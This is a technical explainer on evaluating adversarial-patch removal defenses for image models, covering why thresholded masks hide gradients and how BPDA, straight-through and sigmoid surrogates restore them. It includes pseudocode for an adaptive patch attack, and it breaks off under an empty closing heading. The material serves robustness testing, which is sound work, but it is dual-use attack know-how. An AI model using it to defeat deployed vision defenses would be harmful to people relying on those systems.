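# Testing Patch Removal Defenses by Attacking Through Their Masking and Inpainting Steps

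## What is a patch removal pipeline, and where does its gradient disappear?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make a model err. Patches are one kind of adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a neural network gets it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes spread over the whole image and too faint for a person to notice. A patch is easy to notice but covers only a small part of the scene, so an attacker can print it as a sticker and put it on a real object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labeled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

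A patch removal pipeline tries to remove the patch before the image reaches the model. It locates the suspicious region, cuts it out with a yes-or-no mask, fills the hole, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier or object detector (the downstream model), which needs no retraining. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) still describes locating patches and then masking or inpainting them as a prevailing approach. But some of these pipelines did well in their first tests only because the attack had no usable gradient to follow.

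### The attacker and the standard attack

A threat model sets out what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. The usual threat model for patches is white-box, where the attacker knows the downstream model's architecture and weights, as well as the defense and its thresholds. If the defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn.

The attacker may change one bounded region and nothing else. *CertMask* (2025) writes this as

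x_adv = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

where x is the clean image, r is a map equal to 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, z is arbitrary content, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, let the attacker pick the location too, and require only that pixel values stay in the valid range from 0 to 1. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) likewise sets no limit on how far a pixel may move. The region itself can be very small. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used squares of 42×42 pixels in images of 299×299, about 2% of the area.

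This freedom also justifies removal. If the attacker can overwrite every pixel in the region, nothing of the original scene survives there, and *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) points out that masking the region then loses no information.

To find a good patch, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. The attacker picks a loss L that is large when the model is wrong. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, gives the derivative of L with respect to every input pixel. The attack moves each pixel a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss, then clips ("projects") the result back into the allowed set, and repeats. Restricted to a patch P, one step is

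P ← clip(P + α · sign(∂L/∂P), 0, 1)

and pixels outside the patch never move. Liu and colleagues run 200 steps of size 0.01. A pixel needs only 100 such steps to go from black to white, so the attack can reach any patch at all, provided the signs point somewhere useful.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, because PGD runs from many random starting points ended at very similar loss values. They ran those experiments on ordinary differentiable networks, so the conjecture doesn't support a claim of robustness for a pipeline that returns a gradient of zero.

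### Inside the pipeline

Most removal pipelines fit one formula:

M = 1[p(x) > t],  x′ = x(1 − M) + cM

Here p(x) is the output of the localizer, which scores each pixel for belonging to a patch. The mask M is 1 where the score exceeds a threshold t, marking the pixel for removal, and 0 elsewhere. The fill c replaces the removed pixels, and the downstream model receives the result, x′.

Liu and colleagues' defense, SAC, uses a trained segmentation network as its localizer, sets t to 0.5 and fills with black. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same threshold but fills with the dataset's average pixel value. Its mask is inverted, with 1 marking the pixels to keep. An earlier defense, from Hayes's *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (2018), has no trained localizer. It starts from a saliency map, which measures how strongly each pixel influences the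 classifier's output. The influential pixels tend to form a dense cluster around a patch and are more spread out in a natural image.

The threshold is rarely the only discrete step. After thresholding the saliency map, Hayes closes small holes with erosion and dilation, which shrink and grow the regions of a 0/1 map. The defense then discards any connected region smaller than a minimum area, repeats the erosion and dilation, and multiplies the image by the resulting map. Xu and colleagues use only dilation, to catch patch pixels that their localizer misses at the border. Erosion, dilation and the removal of small regions all turn one 0/1 map into another.

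SAC adds a search that assumes the patch is a square of unknown size. On the COCO dataset, it tries squares with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels at every position. For each candidate square, it counts the pixels on which the square and the segmenter's mask disagree. If that count divided by the square's area is at most a tolerance γ, the whole square goes into the final mask. The search starts at γ = 0.1 and raises it to 0.37, then 0.56 and so on for up to 15 rounds, stopping at the first round that yields any square. If no round does, the pipeline treats the image as free of patches. A tiny change in the segmenter's output can therefore change the round at which the search stops, which can change a large block of the mask.

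The fill can be discrete as well. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from small pieces of clean images, and the choices of which pieces to use and where to cut them have no derivative. When the location of the patch is known, Hayes instead uses an inpainting method by Alexandru Telea, which is smooth for a fixed mask. It works inward from the edge of the hole and computes each missing pixel as a weighted combination of known neighbors.

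### The product rule on a masked pixel

Let gⱼ be the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel j of the cleaned image x′. The downstream model is an ordinary network, so backpropagation supplies gⱼ without difficulty. The attacker needs the derivative with respect to the pixels of the original input, and the product rule gives it:

∂L/∂xᵢ = gᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼ(cⱼ − xⱼ) ∂Mⱼ/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼMⱼ ∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ

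The first term is the direct path from a pixel to the model. For a removed pixel, Mᵢ = 1, so the factor (1 − Mᵢ) makes this term zero.

The sum in the middle is the path through the mask. Changing pixel i can change the localizer's scores, at i or elsewhere, and so change what the pipeline removes. This is the effect an attacker most wants to exploit. But M jumps between 0 and 1 when a score crosses t and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the same obstacle in networks built from threshold units, where the loss is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and standard backpropagation cannot train the network.

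The last sum is the gradient's contribution through the fill. It is zero for a constant fill, such as black or the dataset mean. An inpainted fill depends on the image, but a method like Telea's uses only pixels outside the hole, so a patch entirely inside the hole does not affect the fill.

For a correctly masked patch, every term of the gradient is exactly zero at every patch pixel. Suppose the localizer gives a patch pixel a score of 0.80 against a threshold of 0.5, and a small nudge lowers the score to 0.79. The mask stays at 1, so x′ and the loss don't change. PGD updates each pixel using the sign of its gradient, which is zero here, so the patch is the same after 200 steps as it was at the start.

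If the mask misses part of the patch, those pixels keep the direct term gᵢ and the attack can still change them, but without accounting for detection, because the gradient lacks the term that describes the mask. Hayes described the likely outcome, in which the patch grows stronger until it crosses the area threshold, the pipeline masks it, and the attacker gets no further information for optimizing it. In Hayes's experiments, this often happened well before the classifier predicted the attacker's target class.

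A stalled attack like this doesn't show that the defense is robust, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current patch. A 42×42 color patch consists of 5,292 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and over that space the loss has large flat regions with abrupt jumps where the mask changes. A successful patch might lie just past one of these jumps, with scores slightly under t and content that still fools the classifier, but PGD has no slope to follow toward it from the flat region. Whether such a patch exists depends on the localizer and the downstream model. The threshold's derivative can't show this, because it is zero both for a perfect localizer and for a bad one that happened to catch the starting patch.

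True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under the worst allowed patch. Chiang and colleagues point out that any particular attack gives only an upper bound on it, and a weak attack can give a very loose one. They tested Hayes's defense with 42×42 patches confined to the corners of ImageNet photographs. An attack that ignored the defense left accuracy at 56%. An attack that included the defense, with a substitute derivative for the non-differentiable step, left it at 13%. Both runs used the same defense and classifier, so the first attack had missed patches that would have succeeded.

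### Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

The 56% came from a non-adaptive attack, which the attacker computes against the downstream model alone, as if there were no defense. Xu and colleagues call this "downstream-only". Such an attack never stalls, because the downstream model is differentiable, but its loss does not include the localizer. It also tends to produce the patches that a trained localizer detects best. Liu and colleagues first trained their segmenter on images they had made by attacking the undefended detector, so a high score against similar patches is mostly evidence that the segmenter learned its training set.

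An adaptive attack targets the whole pipeline. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an attack built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. Running PGD end to end through a thresholded mask would meet that definition but still get zero gradients. A useful adaptive attack needs a surrogate gradient, a substitute derivative for the backward pass. The general technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defense on the forward pass and differentiates a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass. Its simplest form, the straight-through estimator, treats the threshold's derivative as 1.

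The gap between the two kinds of test can be wide even when no gradient is missing. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a patch against infrared vision-language models that succeeded 94.33% of the time with no defense. Adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images, cut that rate to 15.33%, but re-optimizing the patch against the hardened model raised it to 78.00%. The first test was misleading because its patch had not been optimized against the hardened model. Tests of a removal pipeline can mislead for the same reason, and also because of the zero gradient.

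### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues named the general problem "obfuscated gradients". A defense has obfuscated gradients when its design necessarily leaves gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient, although adversarial inputs may still exist. The designer need not intend this. For example, thresholding a score map is the obvious way to make a mask, and it removes the gradient as a side effect. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients, and a removal pipeline can contain any of them.

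Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, usually because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation. The threshold, erosion and dilation, the removal of small regions, SAC's search over squares, and fills such as quilting can all cause them. The exactly zero gradient on a masked patch also counts as shattered, though "vanishing" might seem a more natural word.

Stochastic gradients arise when the defense makes random choices at test time, such as how to transform the image before locating the patch or what content to fill in on each run. A gradient from one draw may be misleading for the next, so attackers average gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

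Gradients can vanish or explode in very long computations, such as when a defense feeds its output back into itself many times. Backpropagation then multiplies a long chain of factors, and the product can become extremely small or large. In a removal pipeline, this is likely to happen in a generative model that restores the image over many iterations.

Current defenses differ in which of these problems they are likely to have. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort 11 of them by principle in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. SAC and PAD segment the patch, while LGS, Zmask and Jedi rely on hand-made assumptions about how patches look. In both groups, a hard threshold is the first thing to check for. DIFFender and NutNet use generative models. DIFFender's is a diffusion model, which denoises an image over repeated steps with random noise, so a diffusion pipeline that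 also thresholds its mask can have all three problems.

### The 2018 re-attack study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, to find out how common obfuscated gradients were in published work. The defenses' papers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical certificate, and they addressed faint changes to the whole image, not patches. The team attacked each defense under the threat model in its own paper, so that nobody could attribute a successful attack to a different threat model.

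Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

| Defense | What it does | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each color value into a row of 0/1 threshold results | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
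| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance to neighbors | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Drops neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward likelier ones with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Does much the same with a different generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

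The datasets and attack budgets differ from row to row, so the percentages don't rank the defenses.

Two of these cases closely resemble patch removal. Thermometer encoding compares each pixel value with a series of levels and records a 1 for every level it exceeds, the same operation that makes a mask. Its inventors knew that ordinary gradient descent could not pass through this step, so they built a special attack, but it left a model without adversarial training at 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass and replaced it with a clipped ramp in the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at about half that budget.

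One of the input transformations drops random pixels and restores them by an optimization procedure, and another rebuilds the image by quilting together clean pieces. The strongest transformation kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests, but its accuracy fell to zero under an attack that used BPDA for the non-differentiable part and EOT for the randomness.

The other two of the nine defenses used forms of adversarial training, and the team could not push their accuracy below what the original papers claimed. This makes the results for the other seven more convincing, because the same team, using the same tools, did not break every defense it tried.

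Defense papers soon began to include adaptive attacks routinely, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen later defenses from major conferences and circumvented all of them without new techniques, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

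## How does an attack get a gradient through a thresholded mask?

The main choice in adapting an attack to a removal pipeline is which derivative to use where the threshold's own derivative is zero. Papers often describe this choice in a word or two, such as "BPDA" or "straight-through", but attacks described by the same term can push a patch in opposite directions.

### The real defense forward, a smooth stand-in backward

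Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA for any network that contains an operation without a useful derivative. Call that operation h. The attacker picks a differentiable function h̃ whose outputs are close to those of h, and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the complete, unmodified defense forward, including h, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the output of h in the ordinary way.
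3. Multiply by the derivative of h̃ where the chain rule requires the derivative of h.
4. Backpropagate from there to the patch and take a PGD step.

The loss value therefore always comes from the real defense, and the approximation affects only the direction of the step. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth function in both passes, but this failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. In a removal pipeline, a soft mask with a value of 0.7 lets 30% of each patch pixel through, so the attack could produce a patch that works behind a partly transparent mask, which the real defense never produces.

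Because each step is only roughly right, BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack on a differentiable network.

The straight-through estimator (STE), which replaces the threshold with the identity function in the backward pass, comes from work on training neural networks. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credited it to a 2012 online lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Yin and colleagues trace the idea back further, to the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s, which also treats the threshold as the identity function when updating its weights.

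Bengio and colleagues tested the straight-through estimator on gates that work much like a mask. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, 2,000 gates with values of 0 or 1 multiplied the hidden units, and the network had to learn which units to switch off for each image. The version with straight-through gates had a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of seven versions, compared with 1.60% for the best version with ordinary differentiable gates. However, Bengio and colleagues called the estimator clearly biased. They said that it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that nothing guarantees this when the gradient passes through more layers. Between the mask and a patch pixel, the gradient usually passes through dozens of layers.

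### Three surrogates that share a name

With a constant fill, only the direct path and the path through the mask remain in the gradient at pixel i:

∂L/∂xᵢ = gᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼ(cⱼ − xⱼ) ∂Mⱼ/∂xᵢ

An attacker can put the stand-in around the whole defense or only at the threshold, and can choose its shape.

*Identity for the whole defense.* Here the backward pass treats the cleaned image x′ as if it were x, which gives

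∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ gᵢ

The mask no longer appears in the formula, and the localizer plays no part in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues described this version as a special case of BPDA for preprocessors whose output stays close to their input. It is also the easiest to run. The *advertorch v0.1* toolbox (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) has a BPDA wrapper that keeps a defense's forward pass and replaces its backward pass with that of any function the user supplies. The paper's example supplies the identity and wraps the entire defense in one line of code.

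The approximation suits some defenses well, such as JPEG compression, which changes an image only slightly. Liu and colleagues attacked JPEG compression this way on COCO with 100×100 patches, measuring mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors, where higher is better. A detector using JPEG compression scored 37.2% against patches computed without regard to the defense, but 18.0% against the identity attack, not far above the 14.4% of a detector with no defense.

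A removal pipeline is close to the identity everywhere except on the patch, where it can turn a white pixel black. While the mask covers the whole patch, the output x′ does not depend on the patch, so the gradient gᵢ is the same at every step. Each patch pixel then moves in a fixed direction until it reaches 0 or 1. This produces a high-contrast pattern that might work well if the pipeline didn't remove it, but the attack has done nothing to prevent its removal.

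Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, give some evidence of how the identity attack weakens as a defense moves away from the identity. Their defense adds strong noise to each image by running an attack on a second network. They varied that network and measured the average distance between the original and transformed images, defined as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When this distance was 0.005, the identity attack left 30.6% accuracy. At 0.272 it left 80.5%, barely below the accuracy on clean images. The rise could reflect growing robustness, as Xiao and Zheng interpret it, or a surrogate that fits the defense less and less well. Their strongest attack overall still left 78.1%, but it transferred images from a different network and used no gradient of the defense.

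*Identity at the threshold only.* The attacker can instead keep the localizer in the backward pass and replace only the derivative of the threshold, so that ∂Mⱼ/∂xᵢ ≈ ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ gᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼ(cⱼ − xⱼ) ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ

Liu and colleagues attacked their own defense, SAC, with this kind of surrogate. The sum gives a masked pixel a nonzero gradient even though its direct term is still zero. The product gⱼ(cⱼ − xⱼ) estimates how the loss would change if the pipeline replaced pixel j with the fill, and ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ measures how pixel i affects the score that triggers the replacement. Together they push the patch toward content that the localizer scores lower wherever replacing a pixel would hurt the attack. Because the sum covers every pixel in the image, the attack can also raise scores outside the patch and make the pipeline remove part of the object that the model should recognize.

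The estimate has weaknesses besides the threshold. The downstream model computes gⱼ on the masked image, and the formula assumes that slope holds all the way from the fill color to the patch's color, which may be a large change. If a patch pixel already has the fill's color, the factor (cⱼ − xⱼ) is zero, so an attack on a pipeline that fills with black should not start from a black patch.

*A sigmoid at the threshold.* The third choice replaces the jump with a smooth ramp, sⱼ = σ((pⱼ − t)/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The temperature τ sets how wide the ramp is. Its derivative gives

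∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ gᵢ(1 − Mᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼ(cⱼ − xⱼ) · (1/τ)sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) · ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ

This is the previous formula with a weight on each pixel's score. The weight is largest for scores at the threshold and falls off on both sides, quickly if τ is small. Xu and colleagues used a sigmoid in their attacks on PatchZero.

### A defense with one pixel

These surrogates behave differently even on a one-pixel image. Let the localizer's score be p(x) = σ(10(x − 0.6)), with a threshold of 0.5 and a fill of 0, so the pipeline removes the pixel whenever x is above 0.6. Suppose the attacker wants to maximize the brightness of the cleaned pixel x′, so L = x′ and g = 1. The best choice is x = 0.6, the brightest value the pipeline keeps.

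The attack starts at x = 0.9. The score there is σ(3) ≈ 0.953, the mask is 1, and x′ is 0. The true gradient is 0, so an attack without a surrogate never changes x.

If the backward pass treats the whole defense as the identity, the gradient is +1. The attack then brightens the pixel until it reaches 1, but this makes the localizer even more confident, and x′ is still 0.

When the backward pass replaces the threshold with the identity, the gradient through the mask depends on the localizer's slope, which is 10p(1 − p) ≈ 0.45 at the starting point. The gradient is (0 − 0.9) × 0.45 ≈ −0.41, so the pixel correctly gets darker. With signed steps of 0.01, it reaches 0.6 after 30 steps, where the mask switches off and x′ jumps from 0 to 0.6. The direct term is 1 for a visible pixel, and the localizer's slope at 0.6 is 2.5, so the surrogate gradient is now 1 − 0.6 × 2.5 = −0.5. The pixel therefore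 keeps getting darker until the two terms cancel, near 0.50.

The sigmoid's derivative scales the mask term in the gradient. At the starting point, with τ = 0.1, the derivative is about 0.106 and the gradient is −0.043. With τ = 0.01, the gradient is about −10⁻¹⁸.

| Surrogate | Gradient at x = 0.9 | Where x ends up | Cleaned pixel x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true gradient) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Identity, whole defense | +1 | 1 | 0 |
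| Identity, threshold only | −0.41 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 1 | −0.097 | back and forth across 0.6 | alternates between 0.6 and 0 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | −0.043 | about 0.51 | about 0.51 |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.01 | about −10⁻¹⁸ | 0.9 in practice | 0 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic −10⁻¹⁸ would work as well as −0.41. But programs usually compute the sigmoid's derivative as s(1 − s), and here s differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁰, which is too little for standard 32-bit or 64-bit numbers to represent. The computer rounds s to 1 and gets a derivative of exactly zero. A steep sigmoid therefore brings back the vanishing gradient that the attacker was trying to avoid, because it approximates the threshold so closely.

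A steep sigmoid works better once the pixel is close to the boundary. An attack with τ = 0.01 that starts just below 0.6 settles near 0.58, compared with 0.51 for τ = 0.1. So an attacker can use a large τ to get out of the mask, then a smaller one to refine the patch.

At τ = 1, the ramp is so wide that the mask term is only about a quarter as large as with the identity. The direct term outweighs the mask term when the pixel is visible and makes it brighter, but when the mask covers the pixel, the mask term makes it darker. The pixel's value alternates between 0.60 and 0.61, so x′ alternates between 0.6 and 0. Whether the final patch succeeds depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

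In several of these runs, the last patch is not the best one. The run that uses the identity at the threshold passes through the optimum on its way to 0.50. Even the run that uses the identity for the whole defense would find the optimum if it started at x = 0.5, because the pixel would pass 0.6 on its way up before the mask covered it. An attack should therefore start from several random patches and save the patch with the highest loss so far. Saving that patch takes no extra computation of the loss, since BPDA already computes the real defense's loss at every step.

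### When does a surrogate point the right way?

The overshoot at 0.6 has a counterpart in the theory of the straight-through estimator. Yin and colleagues analyzed a network with two layers of weights, binary units and normally distributed inputs. They compared three stand-ins for the threshold: the identity, the ReLU max(x, 0), and a ReLU clipped at 1. For all three, they proved that the expected surrogate gradient never points against the gradient of the average loss, meaning that their inner product is never negative.

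This does not guarantee that training ends at a good solution. With the ReLU and the clipped ReLU, the surrogate gradient is zero only where training should be able to stop, and the loss falls steadily if the steps are small. With the identity, the surrogate gradient can be nonzero at a local minimum, so training can approach the minimum and then move away from it.

Yin and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when they trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset with its activations rounded to 4 bits. It reached 91.24% accuracy with the clipped ReLU, 86.59% with the ReLU, and 54.16% with the identity. They then continued training the two better networks with the identity at a tiny learning rate, and the training loss rose significantly within 20 passes over the data.

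It is uncertain how much of this carries over to patch attacks. The proofs concern a loss averaged over unlimited random data. This average is smooth even though the loss on each example changes in steps, so there is a true gradient for the surrogate to agree with. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (2026) also describes these results as applying to the averaged gradient, and it cites a simple convex problem on which BinaryConnect, a related method for training binary weights, fails to converge. An attacker who optimizes a patch for one photograph has no average over data, and the true gradient through the mask is zero. In that case, "the right direction" can only mean one in which a step of some size raises the loss.

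Recent work on training still assumes this kind of agreement instead of proving it. *SURGE* (2026), which studies networks with binary weights and activations, treats the straight-through estimator as a tractable but biased approximation of an ideal surrogate, and assumes that the two point in similar directions on average. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) offers the general rule of thumb that a biased estimate can help if it is probably similar in direction and magnitude to the gradient it replaces. The one-pixel defense shows why magnitude matters even to an attack that takes signed steps. The attack takes the sign of the sum of the direct term and the mask term, so an oversized mask term can reverse that sign.

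### Identity or sigmoid at the threshold?

Nobody seems to have settled which surrogate is stronger at the threshold. Xu and colleagues believed SAC's identity surrogate was weaker than their own sigmoid, but they did not compare the two directly because the defenses appeared at almost the same time and SAC's code was not yet public. Liu and colleagues called the straight-through attack the strongest they had found against SAC, but the alternatives they describe changed how the attack handled SAC's search for squares. They did not report trying a sigmoid at the segmenter's threshold.

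The formulas suggest that sigmoid BPDA could be almost the same as the identity, work better, or fail, depending on the temperature τ, which Xu and colleagues do not give. With a threshold of 0.5 and τ = 1, the sigmoid's weight is 0.25 for a score at the threshold and 0.235 for a score of 1, so on a fully masked patch the sigmoid and the identity would take nearly the same signed steps. At τ = 0.1, the weights are 2.5 and about 0.07, so the attack concentrates on pixels whose mask values are closest to flipping. This could help, since a pixel with a score of 0.55 is much easier to unmask than one with a score of 0.99. At τ = 0.01, a pixel with a score of 0.8 has a weight of about 10⁻¹¹, and an attack on a confidently masked patch would hardly move.

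Results from training networks are also inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues tried multiplying their gradient by the derivative of a sigmoid, but got better results without it. Yin and colleagues found large differences between surrogates, and the identity performed worst. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (2024) proves that a wide class of positive surrogates can be replaced by the straight-through estimator with little effect on training, once the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient by its recent size, no adjustment is needed. This is limited evidence that the choice hardly matters in a patch attack, because the theorem for Adam requires a surrogate with a positive lower bound, and a weight of 10⁻¹¹ is effectively zero. The theorems also concern a network's weights during training. In a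 patch attack, the contributions of many scores add up at each patch pixel, so their relative weights can change the sign of the total.

A straight-through estimator can still lose the gradient, depending on where in the localizer the attack applies it. A segmentation network typically computes an unbounded number for each pixel, called a logit, and converts it to a probability p with a sigmoid. If the attack applies the identity to the probability, the backward pass still includes the sigmoid's derivative, p(1 − p). For a logit of 20 this is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to zero. Applying the identity to the logit avoids this problem and gives the same mask, because p > 0.5 is the same condition as a logit above 0. It is also closer to what Bengio and colleagues recommended, since their preferred estimator skipped the sigmoid too.

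The logit is unbounded, which can make the bias worse. In the one-pixel defense, the logit is 10(x − 0.6), which has a slope of 10 everywhere, so the gradient for a visible pixel becomes 1 − 10x and the attack darkens the pixel to 0.1. The probability stays between 0 and 1, where the identity and the clipped ReLU are the same function. This may be why the identity does better with the probability than Yin and colleagues' results would suggest. The logit is therefore best used only when the localizer is so confident that the probability gives no gradient.

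None of these attacks is clearly the best, so it makes sense to run them all. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. An image then counts as robust only if the attack fails with the identity and with the sigmoid at every temperature tried.

### Erosion, dilation and region filters

An attacker could use a separate surrogate for every step that cleans up the mask after thresholding, but the surrogates' errors can build up. Xiao and Zheng's defense repeats a non-differentiable update several times, and they attacked it by substituting smooth functions in every repetition. The attack worked when the defense ran one or two repetitions, but found hardly any adversarial images when it ran more than four. The defenders designed this attack themselves, so a better one might have worked against more repetitions, but the result is still a reason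 to use as few surrogates as possible.

The attacker needs no extra surrogate for erosion and dilation. Dilation marks a pixel for removal if any pixel in a small window around it is marked, and erosion keeps a mark only if every pixel in the window is marked. Some score in the window exceeds the threshold t exactly when the largest one does, and all of them exceed t exactly when the smallest one does. So the attacker can replace dilation with a maximum filter over the unthresholded scores and erosion with a minimum filter, then apply the threshold once at the end. The final mask is identical to the defense's. Both filters are standard differentiable layers, and they send the gradient to the pixel with the largest or smallest score in the window.

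The removal of small regions is harder, because it depends on how pixels connect. One solution is to compute which regions the defense keeps and treat that map as a constant in the backward pass:

```
defend(x):
    s = localizer(x)                    # one score per pixel
    s = max_filter(min_filter(s))       # erosion, then dilation
    keep = large_regions(s > t)         # 0/1 map, held constant
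    s = keep * s
    hard = (s > t)                      # the defense's real mask
    soft = s                            # or sigmoid((s - t) / tau)
    M = hard + soft - constant(soft)    # value: hard; slope: soft
    return x * (1 - M) + c * M

attack(image):
    best_loss = -infinity
    for each restart:
        P = random patch
        repeat N times:
            L = loss(model(defend(paste(P, image))))
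            if L > best_loss: best_loss = L; best = P
            P = clip(P + alpha * sign(dL/dP), 0, 1)
    return best
```

The line that defines M implements BPDA. In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel and leave the real mask. In the backward pass, the program ignores the constant copy, so only the gradient of the soft mask remains. If the defense applies more erosion or dilation after removing small regions, the attacker can apply more filters to s before the last threshold.

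If the attack holds the map of regions constant, the mask term is zero in any marked region too small for the defense to keep, so the attack strengthens the patch there without regard to detection. Once the region crosses the area limit, the mask term appears and pushes the scores down again. In Hayes's experiments the attack stalled at this point because it had no such term. The attack can instead pass the gradient through the filter as if the filter removed nothing. This discourages high scores from the start but may hold back patches that the filter would have let through. It isn't obvious in advance which approach works better. For one of the discrete steps in SAC's shape completion, Liu and colleagues got stronger attacks in most settings by using no surrogate at all.

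Rewriting a defense this way can introduce mistakes, such as a window that is one pixel too wide. The evaluator should check that the rewritten defense produces the same masks as the original on clean and attacked images, and score the saved patches using the original code.

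## What changes when the hole is zeroed, averaged or inpainted?

After the pipeline cuts out a patch, the fill determines whether the patch has another route to the downstream model. In the product rule, this route is the last sum, Σⱼ gⱼMⱼ ∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ, which is zero when the fill is constant. Current defenses use different fills. According to *Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025), PAD blackens the region it suspects, NutNet turns it gray, and Jedi inpaints it, as does the paper's own defense.

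### Constant fills

When the fill is black, gray or the dataset mean, the attacker can only change the mask or use pixels that the mask misses. The attack therefore needs a surrogate for the mask but not for the fill.

The fill color still affects the attack, because the surrogate gradient through the mask contains the factor (cⱼ − xⱼ). For a patch pixel of 0.9, this factor is −0.9 with a black fill and −0.4 with a gray fill of 0.5. A patch optimized against one fill color may therefore be a poor test of a defense that uses another.

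If the hole is filled with the average of the attacked image, the fill value varies with the patch. In an image of N pixels, every pixel contributes 1/N to the average, including the patch pixels that the pipeline is about to remove. The effect is small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a patch covering 5% of the image can shift the average by at most 0.05, and the whole hole shifts by the same amount. Averaging only the pixels outside the hole prevents this.

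### Telea's inpainting

Inpainting makes the fill depend on the surrounding scene. Telea (2004), in *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*, computes a missing pixel p from the known pixels q within a small radius:

c_p = Σ_q w(p,q) [x_q + ∇x_q · (p − q)] / Σ_q w(p,q)

Each source pixel contributes its own value plus a correction for the local slope of the image, ∇x_q. The weight w is larger for sources that are close to p, lie along the direction of the fill, and are about as far from the hole's original edge as p is. The method works inward, using each filled pixel as a source for the next ones.

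The weights don't depend on color. For a fixed mask, the order and the weights are fixed, so the fill is a linear function of the visible pixels, c = Wx. Its derivative is the matrix W, and a visible pixel q gains the extra gradient Σ_p g_p W_pq, where p runs over the hole. An attacker who rewrites the method as tensor operations gets this term from ordinary backpropagation. W changes abruptly when the mask changes, so the attack has to recompute it at every step.

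OpenCV's inpainting function, the usual library routine, doesn't provide this gradient. It takes an 8-bit image and an 8-bit mask, as BogoToBogo's *python opencv3 Image reconstruction Inpainting Interpolation* documents, and returns an image that the attacker's program treats as a constant. BPDA solves this by calling the library in the forward pass and differentiating the rewritten version in the backward pass.

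Hayes tested Telea's method with the patch's location given, so the scores measure how well inpainting replaces what the patch covered. Against untargeted LaVAN patches on the VGG-19 classifier, the defense recovered 99.0% of successfully attacked images when the patch covered 2% of the picture, but 68.5% when it covered a quarter. Telea had already reported that the method blurs regions thicker than 10 to 15 pixels, and a typical patch is 42×42 pixels.

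### How one missed pixel spreads

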